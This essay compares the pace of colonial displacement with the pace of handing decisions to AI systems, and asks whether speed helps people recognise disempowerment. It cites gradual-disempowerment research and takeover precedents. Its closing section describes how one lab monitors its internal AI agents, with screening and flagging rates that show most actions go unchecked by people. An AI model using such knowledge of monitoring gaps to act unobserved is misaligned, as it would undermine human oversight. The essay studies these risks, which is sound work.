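# Would the speed of AI delegation help people recognise displacement, or make them recognise it too late?

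## What does the comparison ask, and what counts as recognition?

European colonial powers and their settlers usually took land, authority and trade from other peoples over decades. Many of the steps were small, such as a mission, a lease, a fort or a new court. The people being displaced often united in response only after they had lost much of what they had. Companies, governments and individuals are now handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, over years rather than decades. Some researchers think this transfer could leave people with little influence over their own economies, cultures and states. If they are right, the faster pace could matter a good deal, though it is not obvious whether it would help people recognise their displacement or make them recognise it too late.

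A slow change can outlast everyone who remembers what came before it, and people born partway through have no particular reason to object because they have never known anything else. People living through a five-year change can remember how things were and compare, which is a reason to expect fast delegation to provoke resistance. But legislatures, courts, unions and professional bodies need time to act, and they do not necessarily need less of it when events speed up. Fortune (2023) reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this worry at a festival, saying that human beings adapt very well but need time to do so, "and we don't have this time."

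Few writers have compared the pace of colonisation with the pace of AI. The columnist Ross Douthat (2026) comes closest, in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*. He writes that the full import of the New World took "decades, centuries even" to become clear, and that whatever is coming with AI is coming much faster. But he takes the view of a European in 1500 wondering what the explorers have found, and does not ask how events looked to the people already living there. Koohan Paik-Mander does write from their side. She compares five centuries of extraction from Indigenous Peoples with the "staggering" pace at which the AI industry now seeks resources, and argues that the sooner people understand what is happening, the sooner they can find the places to intervene. However, she is writing about land, water and minerals, not the delegation of decisions. Other writing on AI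 as colonialism is even less concerned with this comparison. The critics in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) object to companies gathering data from marginalised groups, often without consent, and say little about pace. The arguments that speed helps and that it hurts have therefore developed separately, the first mostly in political commentary and the second in labour economics and writing on AI risk.

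The contrast between slow colonial displacement and fast AI delegation is only approximate. Some conquests were quick. Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes a handful of minor explorers who subdued huge regions within a few years. AI's effects may also be slow. *Lab vs. Life* summarises the view known as "AI as normal technology", which holds that the impact will be large but will take decades to arrive. If so, delegation would proceed at roughly the colonial pace, and there would be much less reason to ask how its speed affects recognition.

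The claim that delegation could amount to displacement owes most to *Position*, a 2025 conference paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental AI adoption, without any sudden seizure of power, and they call this *gradual disempowerment*. Institutions now need people to do the work, make the decisions, produce the art and keep one another company, and this need gives people influence over them. As machine alternatives become more competitive in one function after another, institutions need people less, and people lose some of that influence. Losses in one domain then add to losses in the next, because economic power shapes politics and cultural narratives, while cultural shifts alter how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

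*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value. But it finds no argument that the people running the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursuing goals their makers did not intend. This objection narrows the thesis, but most people would still be displaced if they lost their influence to a few others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress, which organised resistance might interrupt. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the process is gradual only compared with the standard story of sudden takeover. It may not take many years, so it could be fast compared with colonial displacement.

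### The terms, in one benefits office

Suppose caseworkers at a county benefits office read every claim for housing support and decide which families to see first. Then they start using an AI system to summarise the claims. They still read whatever seems important and set the order themselves. This is *adoption*, which means any use of AI, even if people hand no decisions over to it.

The next year the system proposes an order, which the caseworkers review before accepting. A year later they review only the claims the system marks as doubtful. By then the office has moved to *delegation*, which means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before, with less human checking than before. This change is easy to miss in statistics, because a count of offices that use AI measures adoption but not how much those offices delegate.

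Delegation need not be a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, distinguishes deference from disempowerment for individual users. Deferring to the system is not inherently a problem, but it becomes one if the user ends up with, for instance, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really her own. A caseworker who accepts the system's ranking because she has compared it with her own for a year is deferring sensibly.

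Suppose the office's system then begins to refuse incomplete claims by itself, and when a senior caseworker retires, the county leaves the post empty. Nobody would strike over any one of these steps, which makes them *encroachment*, the taking of land, power or functions in steps that each seem too small to fight over. Nobody has to intend the combined result, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible process in which each decision is reasonable on its own, but together the decisions weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

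Whether the staff notice a change depends on their *baseline*, the past state they compare the present with. A caseworker who joined after the ranking system came in will compare this year with the year she joined, while her older colleague remembers reading every letter. *Recognition* is the shared understanding, among enough people to act, that separate steps add up to displacement. The *response lag* is the time between recognition and an effective collective response. In the county, this would include a union meeting, a public hearing, a vote, a budget, and then hiring and training new caseworkers.

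Eventually the last person who can sort claims by hand leaves, and by then the county has long since spent the saved salaries on something else. The office has passed the *point of no easy return*, after which reversal is still possible but would take more resources than a society can or will commit. This threshold is deliberately weaker than the one in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. That analysis scores human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective agency), and a low score describes only the state at the time of assessment, from which people might recover. The weaker threshold fits the question of resistance better, because a society can give up on reversal long before reversal becomes impossible.

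### Four stages of recognition

Between a change and a successful response lie four stages:

1. People notice that something has changed.
2. They read the change as displacement.
3. They know that others read it the same way.
4. They act in time.

Strictly speaking, recognition is complete once people know that others share their interpretation of what is happening. It helps them only if they act in time. A society can complete any of the stages before action and still fail at the next one.

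People can fail to notice displacement because the change is hard to see. In the benefits office, staff might go from checking every ranking to checking one in ten without any claimant knowing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty about armed forces, where control could slip too gradually for anyone to detect until commanders have ceded authority. The proposed remedy is to measure the change over time, with methods like those of forecasting and longitudinal studies, once somebody has defined what to measure. There is no agreed definition yet, which seriously weakens any hope that people will notice displacement as it happens.

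People can also notice a change and like it. Claimants who used to wait a month for a letter and now wait a day notice the difference, but few of them will call it displacement. *Memetic Capture* (2026) takes this furthest, arguing that people can in principle recognise their own economic and political losses, but that cultural loss is "self-concealing" because culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture. If AI systems slowly alter what people want, they may never feel the loss that would move them to resist. Jan Kulveit similarly predicts in the essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will have developed a culture that explains why it is good.

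Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither is supported by measurements. They also seem weaker when change is fast. Preferences would have to shift as quickly as institutions, in people who formed their tastes and loyalties earlier, which is easier to imagine over three generations than over six years. Still, people can disagree about what a fast change means. Douthat hears from some people that AI is about as important as the internet, from others that it is a second Industrial Revolution, and from others that merely human history is ending. He compares himself to a European in 1500 who had to rely on reports from adventurers with every reason to exaggerate.

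Recognition also depends on what people know about one another. Each caseworker may privately think that the job is being hollowed out but suppose, since nobody complains, that her colleagues are content, so no one brings a motion to the union. On a national scale, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* hypothesises that real backlash would come if unemployment rose by two percentage points and there was also a clear public narrative that AI was to blame. Rising unemployment gives people something to notice, but they need the narrative before each can count on the others to see it the same way. Colonised peoples often lacked such a shared narrative. The Tlaxcala, for example, allied with the Spaniards against their old enemies, the Mexica (the Aztecs).

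People may agree on what is happening and still fail to respond effectively. The essay *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* discusses how hard it is, even with centuries of hindsight, to say what the Mexica should have done about Cortés. They could see that strangers with unfamiliar weapons had arrived, but not how many would follow or what they wanted. People can also act together and make matters worse. In 1856, as Kulveit recounts, many Xhosa in southern Africa accepted a prophecy that their ancestors would drive out the British if the Xhosa destroyed their herds and grain. They killed some 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Acting in time therefore has to mean acting effectively in time, which is hard for people who have only just agreed on what is happening to them.

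### The two positions

The case that speed helps has three premises:

1. People notice a large change when it falls within one memory.
2. People resist what they notice as a loss.
3. Their resistance comes before the point of no easy return.

If all three hold, fast delegation is more likely than slow encroachment to meet a resistance that works. The opposing case, that speed hurts, also has three:

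1. An effective collective response takes some minimum time, however plain the threat.
2. Fast delegation uses up that time.
3. Resistance that comes after the point of no easy return fails.

From these it follows that people may see exactly what is happening and still lose.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) presents an economic model of a version of the second case in the labour market. Workers displaced from routine jobs enter a retraining pipeline that can take only so many at a time, and faster adoption concentrates their displacement in a shorter period. Workers in such a model can understand their situation completely and still be unable to get a retraining place. A legislature or a court with a fixed number of hearing days is in some ways like that pipeline, though it can change its own rules in an emergency, which a training college mostly cannot.

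The two positions are partly compatible, since one can believe that people notice fast change and resist losses, and also that responses take time and late ones fail. They disagree about timing. Faster delegation probably brings recognition sooner, but it also brings forward the point after which the change is hard to reverse, and the time needed to respond may hardly change. Suppose the benefits office would reach that point after three years and the county needs two years to respond. Caseworkers and claimants then have one year to reach agreement. If the same change took fifteen years, they would have thirteen, but by then many of those who remember the old office may have left it.

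Each case also has a premise that assumes more than it seems to. "What people notice as a loss" assumes that they already see the change as displacement, which *Memetic Capture* and Kulveit expect them to fail to do. The "minimum time" in the opposing case may not stay fixed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which concerns a future with artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most mental work), argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to exercise that judgement later, until people keep their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and standing to contest what the systems decide. This is a theoretical argument about the 2040s, but the benefits office shows how something similar could happen sooner. A union that demands sorting by hand in the second year can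 call on forty people who know how to do it, but in the sixth year perhaps only four. The response lag would then grow as delegation advanced, which makes the case that speed hurts look stronger than its premises suggest. But slow delegation would also erode the skill, and might do so before anyone thought to object.

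## How long did colonial encroachment take, and did faster expansion bring earlier resistance?

The United States took more than a century to acquire its land from Native peoples. The historian Claudio Saunt mapped the process from 1776 to 1887, and Slate's *Interactive Time-Lapse Map Shows How the U.S. Took More Than 1.5 Billion* (2014) puts the total at more than 1.5 billion acres. In *The invasion of America*, an essay about the map that Kalamu ya Salaam's information blog reposted in 2016, Saunt counts nearly 500 separate cessions, some the size of France and others no more than a hundred acres. That averages four to five a year, so most Native people would have heard of most cessions, if at all, as losses suffered by others.

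The pace varied widely around the average. Native peoples were still the majority in North America in 1750, about 250 years after Europeans first set foot there, and in 1850 they still had formal possession of much of the western half of the continent. They lost most of what remained in about forty years, in a final assault that Saunt describes as "rapid and murderous". Individual peoples could also lose their land very quickly, even though the process was slow across the continent. The Chehalis, in what is now Washington state, had a homeland of about 5 million acres. In 1864 President Lincoln left them a reservation of about 4,000 acres, and in 1886 President Cleveland cut that to 471.

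*Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, by Carlos, Feir and Redish, records when Native nations first ceded any land in each of 1,855 present-day counties. The cumulative share of counties was 10 per cent by 1800, 34 per cent by 1810, 50 per cent by 1820, 76 per cent by 1850 and 92 per cent by 1860. Cessions came in bursts, separated by long periods when comparatively little land changed hands. All such figures are approximate, because they rest on maps that the Bureau of American Ethnology drew in 1899. Saunt warns that the neat boundaries on those maps are a fantasy, since treaties often described borders by watersheds and mountain tops that no surveyor could place exactly.

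After 1887, Native Americans lost most of their remaining land in far smaller pieces. That year's General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, divided reservations into parcels of usually 40 to 160 acres. The government declared the remainder surplus and offered it for sale, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* gives 138 million acres of Native land in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, a loss of 90 million, while the National Library of Medicine puts the loss at more than 86 million. According to Rutgers University Libraries, 60 million acres were lost as cessions or surplus, and the government held the individual parcels in trust for 25 years before the holders could own them outright. Many then sold. This encroachment was very gradual, since a family could lose its land a generation after the law that made the loss possible.

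### Did Native leaders see what was happening?

Many people described slow encroachment while it was under way, which suggests that its slowness did not conceal it. In 1764, as Carlos and colleagues recount, chiefs from 24 nations signed the Treaty of Niagara, which restricted land sales to dealings between nations so that colonists could not buy territory from one owner at a time. In 1786 a confederacy of nations meeting near Detroit told Congress that it would treat a land cession as valid only if the whole confederacy had agreed to it. Its warriors destroyed an American army in 1791, and the confederacy gave up most of Ohio only after they were defeated at Fallen Timbers in 1794.

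The Shawnee leader Tecumseh revived the argument in the next decade. In 1809 William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, bought nearly 3 million acres from the leaders of a few nations. Tecumseh told him the following year that the land belonged to all the nations in common, that village chiefs had no right to sell it alone, and that the Americans were keeping the nations apart to get it. In 1811 the Seneca leader Sagoyewatha, whom Americans called Red Jacket, objected that white people were buying and selling "false rights" to his people's lands. The Supreme Court had allowed such sales in 1810, when it ruled that Georgia could sell a future right to land that its Native owners had not ceded.

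These leaders saw that many separate purchases added up to displacement, and they told one another so. Their speeches survive mostly in translations that American officials or interpreters wrote down, and we can learn less from them about what ordinary villagers thought. Still, the speeches make it hard to conclude that the problem was a failure to recognise displacement.

Uniting was much harder. Tecumseh travelled south in 1811 to recruit the nations there, but the Choctaw leader Pushmataha argued against him, and Harrison marched on Tecumseh's town while he was away. Tecumseh died in battle in 1813. Uniting was difficult partly because a few people could sign away land, so nearly everyone had to refuse to prevent a sale. The Cherokee faced this problem even though they had recognised the threat early and taken Georgia to the Supreme Court, which held in 1832 that the state's laws had no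 force in Cherokee territory. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land. Carlos and colleagues note that the treaty was valid under neither Cherokee nor American law, but the federal government let the army march the Cherokee to Oklahoma anyway. The act that authorised such removals had passed the House of Representatives by five votes.

Delay also weakened the position of Native nations. Around 1790 the federal government had little money and no standing army, and it bought land largely because it thought buying was cheaper than fighting. Carlos and colleagues argue that Native nations had the stronger bargaining position then, and lost it as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. In their statistical model of the time until a county's first cession, even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county raised the chance of a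 cession in a given decade, after allowing for settlers already in the county itself. They also cite Arthur Spirling's analysis of 595 agreements, which found that the wording became harsher over the century. Neither result measures bargaining power directly, and the first could also have arisen because settlers moved towards land they expected the government to open soon. But the two results are consistent and suggest that a union of nations in 1830 would have had far less to bargain with than one in 1790.

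Refusal worked in some places. When officials pressed the Native communities of Michigan to move west in the 1830s, most people refused. Of roughly 8,000 people, 651 left, and by 1850 some 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from their treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think this was probably because settlers wanted Michigan's land less than Georgia's. If so, settlers' demand for land mattered more than how early anyone had noticed the threat.

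### Tasmania: a fast expansion and a fast war

If speed makes displacement easier to see, resistance should come sooner where colonists arrive faster. One test is Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, where Britain founded a penal settlement in 1803. The island had perhaps 3,000 to 7,000 Aboriginal inhabitants at the time. Between 1815 and 1830, the colony's British population grew from about 2,000 to 24,000, and settlers covered much of the best hunting country with sheep. Recorded Aboriginal attacks on colonists averaged 1.7 a year from 1803 to 1823 and 18 a year from 1824 to 1826.

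The historian Ian McFarlane, in the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, links the timing of the fighting to land grants. The colonial government granted settlers 441,871 acres in 1823, ten times as much as in 1821, and the fighting escalated the next year. He counts 126 attacks in 1828. Compared with the American land cessions, which were spread over a century, this response looks almost immediate.

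It is less clear what the attackers had recognised. In January 1828 the colony's governor, George Arthur, reported to London that Aboriginal people were complaining that the whites had taken their country, encroached on their hunting grounds and destroyed the kangaroo they lived on. This complaint, though second-hand, plainly describes displacement. McFarlane, however, writes that the tribes could not "grasp the enormity and speed of the changes thrust upon them". Both accounts could be true, because people can know exactly what they have lost without knowing how many more settlers will arrive.

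In *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land*, Clements (2013) finds that Aboriginal people attacked to resist invasion, but also to avenge particular wrongs and to take food and blankets. Colonists had abducted a great many women, and by the late 1820s the game had gone and hunger was driving people to raid huts. Clements also finds little coordination on either side. Aboriginal people lived in bands of thirty to eighty, spoke several languages, and had no common identity as Aboriginal Tasmanians. Some bands were at war with each other. There was resistance within a year or so of the land boom, but the people resisting never united.

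Arthur declared martial law in November 1828. Two years later he sent 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. In six weeks the line captured a man and a boy. The operation was a military fiasco, though McFarlane thinks it showed Aboriginal people how exposed they had become. Many of the survivors afterwards accepted offers of protection from the government's negotiator, George Augustus Robinson. In February 1835 Robinson reported that he had removed the entire population, though a few people held out in the north-west for several more years. The war killed more than 200 colonists and some 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Robinson's report came twelve years after the large land grants of 1823.

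### New Zealand: about the same speed, a different response

New Zealand's European population grew at a similar rate, from about 2,000 in 1840, when many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, to nearly 60,000 by 1858. Some Māori also resisted almost at once. Te Rauparaha, a powerful chief, opposed land sales in the 1840s, and a dispute over a survey led to deaths on both sides at Wairau in 1843. In the far north, Hōne Heke, who had signed the treaty, was at war with the British by 1845. But other northern Māori fought on the British side, and most of the country was not involved.

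A broader response took longer. In the early 1850s settlers wanted more farmland, and government agents got it by making offers to individual chiefs or small groups of owners, much as Harrison had done in Indiana. From about 1853 Māori revived their tribal councils to discuss land. In May 1854 as many as 2,000 leaders met at Manawapou, in Taranaki, where speakers called for united opposition to sales. The idea of a single Māori king spread through these councils. Its supporters hoped that a king could deal with Queen Victoria's government as an equal and end piecemeal selling. Several chiefs declined the role before the Waikato chief Te Wherowhero accepted, and his supporters crowned him in June 1858.

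Unusually, the delay before a response can be dated here. About four years passed between a large meeting that agreed on the problem and the creation of an institution to deal with it. The institution had a council, magistrates, police, a flag and a newspaper, but Māori in several regions never joined, including the large northern tribe Ngāpuhi. The historian B. J. Dalton remarked that outside Waikato the movement appealed most to younger people, who saw no other way to win the standing that their fathers had gained in war. This counts slightly against the idea that resistance comes from those who remember the old ways, a question that needs separate treatment.

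The King movement allowed Māori to act together, but its visibility was also one of the reasons the colony attacked when it did. Its leaders described a division of territory, with the king's authority on one side of a boundary and the governor's on the other, and one of them wrote that he had no wish to drive the Queen from the island. The governor, Thomas Gore Browne, still considered the movement disloyal. On 9 July 1863 his successor, George Grey, gave Māori living between Auckland and the Waikato an ultimatum to swear allegiance or leave, and troops invaded three days later. After the fighting, the government confiscated 486,500 hectares.

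The king's followers then withdrew into the hills to the south and kept Europeans out of the district until the 1880s. The movement was not simply a failure, as it survived and chose its eighth monarch in 2024. The outcome was very different in Tasmania, where the settler population grew at roughly the same rate. Māori were far more numerous than Aboriginal Tasmanians, numbering perhaps 80,000 in 1840. They also had muskets, long experience with them, and a shared language. Such differences seem to have mattered more than the pace of settlement in determining whether people could unite.

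### California and India

The California Gold Rush was the fastest colonial expansion in this comparison. The non-Native population grew from perhaps 14,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852. Saunt records that colonists began slaving expeditions against Native people after the discovery of gold in 1848, and in 1851 the state's first governor told the legislature to expect a war of extermination. By common estimates, the Native population fell from about 150,000 before the rush to about 30,000 in the early 1870s.

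Some groups fought the miners from 1850, and in 1851 the Cupeño leader Antonio Garra tried to form an alliance across southern California. The attempt lasted only weeks. A leader of the neighbouring Cahuilla captured Garra and handed him over, and a militia shot him in January 1852. Garra had evidently understood what was happening within four years of the first gold, much sooner than the pace of events in the east would suggest, but he then had no time to persuade anyone who doubted him.

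Many more Native Californians chose to negotiate. In 1851 more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties with federal commissioners, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. As Carlos and colleagues recount, the Senate rejected the treaties under pressure from California's own senators, one of whom explained that the reservations contained mineral land and that no army could keep miners off it. The documents were then hidden, and the nations lost the land without compensation. They had responded quickly and thought they had succeeded. The speed of the change did not help them notice that the treaties were void, because nothing they could see around them showed it.

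India had no wave of settlers. Between 1848 and 1856 the East India Company, which governed much of the country for Britain, annexed a series of Indian states, some by conquest and others on the grounds that the ruler had died without a natural heir. It took the large kingdom of Awadh in February 1856. In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. Dispossessed rulers and landholders joined it, and many of the rebels rallied to the elderly Mughal emperor in Delhi.

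Many accounts treat the Indian rebellion of 1857 as a case of fast encroachment provoking resistance within a decade, but some historians deny that annexation was a main cause. They give more weight to the soldiers' grievances over pay, promotion and religion, or to taxes on land. The regional evidence is mixed. Awadh, where many of the soldiers came from, was at the centre of the rebellion. But most of Punjab, which the Company had annexed only eight years before, stayed quiet and even supplied troops to put the revolt down. That may well be because the British had already broken Punjab's army, or because many Punjabis disliked the mutinous soldiers, who had helped to conquer them. Neither explanation has much to do with the speed of annexation.

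Resistance can fail militarily and still deter further encroachment. The British had crushed the rebellion by 1859, but it changed their policy of annexation. In 1858 the Crown took over from the Company, and Queen Victoria, in her proclamation to the people of India, disclaimed any wish for more territory there. Most of the princes who still had their states kept them until independence.

### Explosive settlement

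In *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), the historian James Belich argues that English-speaking settlers overwhelmed local resistance in the nineteenth century because so many arrived during each settlement boom. Until about 1815, most people saw emigration as a frightening last resort, but cheaper transport and a flood of promotional writing then helped make it attractive to millions. According to Eric Richards's (2010) review of the book, Belich finds that settlers went out in spurts of 15 to 20 years. Each boom largely sustained itself because newcomers bought houses, food, tools and transport from one another, so a town could grow for years before it exported much. Then came a crash, usually followed by a recovery based on exports to the old country.

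When colonists came slowly, Indigenous peoples could trade with them, play one power off against another, or beat them in war, as the confederacy near Detroit did in 1791. They had less reason at that stage to set aside old rivalries and unite. A settlement boom gave them more reason to unite, but within a few years there were too many colonists to defeat. In Tasmania in 1815 there were only 2,000 colonists, and relations were calm enough that most bands had no reason to try to expel them. By 1830 they had strong reason to try, but the colonists outnumbered the surviving Aboriginal people by more than twenty to one.

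Belich's booms also lasted almost a generation. Someone who was twenty when a boom began could still be under forty when it ended, and would remember the country as it was before. On this account, people were defeated because they were too few by the time the scale of the change was apparent, and forgetting had little to do with it.

Richards admires the book but doubts parts of its explanation. He thinks "growth leading to growth" is close to a tautology, and that Belich underrates the search for exports that drew settlers from the beginning. He also complains that the book's emphasis on dramatic booms and busts leaves too little room for the slow, laborious work of occupying the land. That last objection matters here because much of the encroachment that people had to recognise took the form of fences, surveys and small farms. Booms are also easier to identify afterwards. Norman Etherington,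 in Australian Book Review's *Great swarm of bees*, says that the settlers resemble a swarm when viewed on Belich's broad scale. But an Aboriginal band on the east coast of Tasmania in 1823 would have seen only a few new shepherds' huts.

### How much can speed explain?

Attacks in Tasmania could have risen without any change in Aboriginal people's recognition of the threat or determination to resist, because there were more colonists in more places to attack. This might explain much of the increase up to 1826, but it cannot easily explain the later rise. McFarlane gives a figure of 126 attacks for 1828, more than seventy times the earlier annual average, whereas the number of colonists rose about twelvefold between 1815 and 1830. The early average is probably too low, since McFarlane describes the official records before 1824 as patchy and suggests that colonists kept quiet about killings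 that carried the death penalty. But it would have to be too low by a very large factor to account for the whole rise.

So resistance probably did intensify, but it is hard to say why. Fast expansion brought more settlers, and with them more kidnapping, more killing, less game and often more disease, any of which can drive people to fight. A man whose wife had been taken by stockmen might attack their hut without recognising that his people were being displaced. If the same number of colonists had arrived in Tasmania over sixty years and behaved in the same way, there might have been nearly as much violence in total, spread over a longer period. We can't isolate the effect of speed in any of these cases, because other conditions changed with it.

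The choice of cases is another weakness. Historians write about wars more readily than about their absence, so a list of famous resistance movements will leave out places where fast encroachment met little organised response. North-west Tasmania was one such place. The Van Diemen's Land Company took possession of 250,000 acres there in 1826, displacing eight tribes. There was violence between these tribes and the company's men, but the tribes took no part in the Black War further east.

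Slow encroachment could still meet effective resistance. Spain colonised New Mexico in 1598 and had only a few thousand settlers there eighty years later. In 1680 the Pueblo towns, whose people spoke several unrelated languages, rose together on a prearranged signal, killed about 400 colonists and expelled the rest for twelve years. Hardly anyone alive could have remembered the country before the Spanish. The Pueblo peoples had far more time than Garra, and far fewer colonists to drive out. This is only one case, but it counts strongly against the view that slow displacement leaves people unable to respond.

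Resistance is also an imperfect measure of recognition. People in Tasmania resisted for several reasons, and understanding that they were all being displaced was only one of them. In Michigan and among the Cherokee, people understood what was happening and did not go to war. Counting attacks therefore misses some recognition and includes some violence that had other causes. Speeches and petitions are better evidence, but they survive mainly from people whose words colonial officials chose to record. More survive from New Zealand and the rest of North America than from Tasmania and California, which may make recognition look later or rarer than it was where the destruction was quickest.

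These comparisons should be applied to AI with a good deal of caution. Colonists came from outside, wanted the land for themselves, and killed many of the people who might have organised against them. An office that delegates decisions to an AI system usually does so by choice and gets something in return, and its staff survive the change and can vote. These differences should make an effective response easier than it was for any of the peoples described here. However, people could see that settlers were strangers and that land had been fenced. Delegation has fewer visible signs, so even good evidence that fast colonisation provoked resistance would not show that fast delegation will.

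When colonial expansion accelerated, some of those affected usually seem to have fought back within a few years, sooner than one would expect if people needed decades to notice. But there is no sign that acceleration made them unite any faster. Tecumseh's brother, the prophet Tenskwatawa, began preaching in 1805, and the alliance the two men built on his following was still incomplete when Harrison burned their town in 1811. Māori took about four years after the meeting at Manawapou to install a king, and the settler population grew by more than half in that time.

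## How fast are decisions passing to AI systems?

The arguments that speed helps and that it hurts both depend on people handing decisions to AI quickly. The figures that commentators usually quote as evidence of this measure how many people and firms use AI, or how much work AI systems do. Very few count the decisions that a system makes without a person checking.

### People and firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they used it to produce goods or services. The share rose to around 9 per cent by mid-2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026) and about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. Much of that jump may come from the new wording, since a firm that used AI only to draft its advertisements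 could now answer yes. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the series, keeps the two questions separate for this reason. On the broader question, the share reached 22 per cent by July 2026.

Firms predicted this growth fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9 per cent did. Around the start of 2026, firms forecast that 22 per cent would be using it within six months, which was also about right. Managers, at least, could see this change coming, whether or not they told their staff.

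A count of firms gives a café the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of firms using AI at the turn of the year rises from 18 to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60 per cent. The paper also finds that 57 per cent of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds said they used it only to help workers with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. Managers may not know everything their staff do with a chatbot, and some may not want to admit they are replacing anyone. Still, most firms that have adopted AI seem not to have delegated much to it.

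### Work

Individuals took up AI faster than firms did. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. But most used it rarely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

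That estimate is more than two years old and predates most use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little prompting. The share of hours must be higher now, though probably not enormously higher outside a few occupations. Business Standard's August 2026 column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey of workers by the accounting firm PwC, in which 14 per cent used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents.

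Programming is very different. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The chief executive of Snap, a social media company, has said that AI writes 65 per cent of its new code. On GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work, a single Anthropic product accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public updates, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

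Programmers do much more than write code, however. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a review of earlier studies in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time on coding. They describe the job as a sandwich, in which engineers decide what to build, build it, and then test it and answer for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two much as they were. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, where AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30 per cent more software releases. If agents had also taken over the deciding and testing, releases would probably have risen far more.

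### Decisions

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) comes closer to measuring delegation than anything else available. It includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where an AI system finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

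Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes the field has no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. If Claude consistently overrated its own part, the index would be too high every month, but this alone would not produce a steep rise. A change in the model doing the rating could produce one, as could a change in how staff write about their work. Some of the rise is therefore uncertain, though only a very large error could account for all of it.

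Work at AL4 may not count as delegation, since a supervisor might read everything Claude produces or almost nothing. Anthropic's figures on oversight partly address this. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. Software screened each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second automated system checked the records afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious went to people.

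Business Today gives the rate of flagging as one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people saw about one in every one or two million through this channel. They saw much more of the agents' work in their ordinary jobs, since they set the agents' tasks and reviewed code. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming. Many of the billion decisions must also have been trivial, such as which file to open. Even so, it seems safe to say that people don't check most of these agents' actions in advance. These figures cover only one month, so they cannot show whether checking has declined, or how quickly.

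Outsiders have had difficulty confirming any of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader complaint that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence outside estimate that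 AI helped Anthropic's staff about as much as if they had all worked 1.5 times as fast. If that is roughly right, people were still doing most of the time-consuming work.

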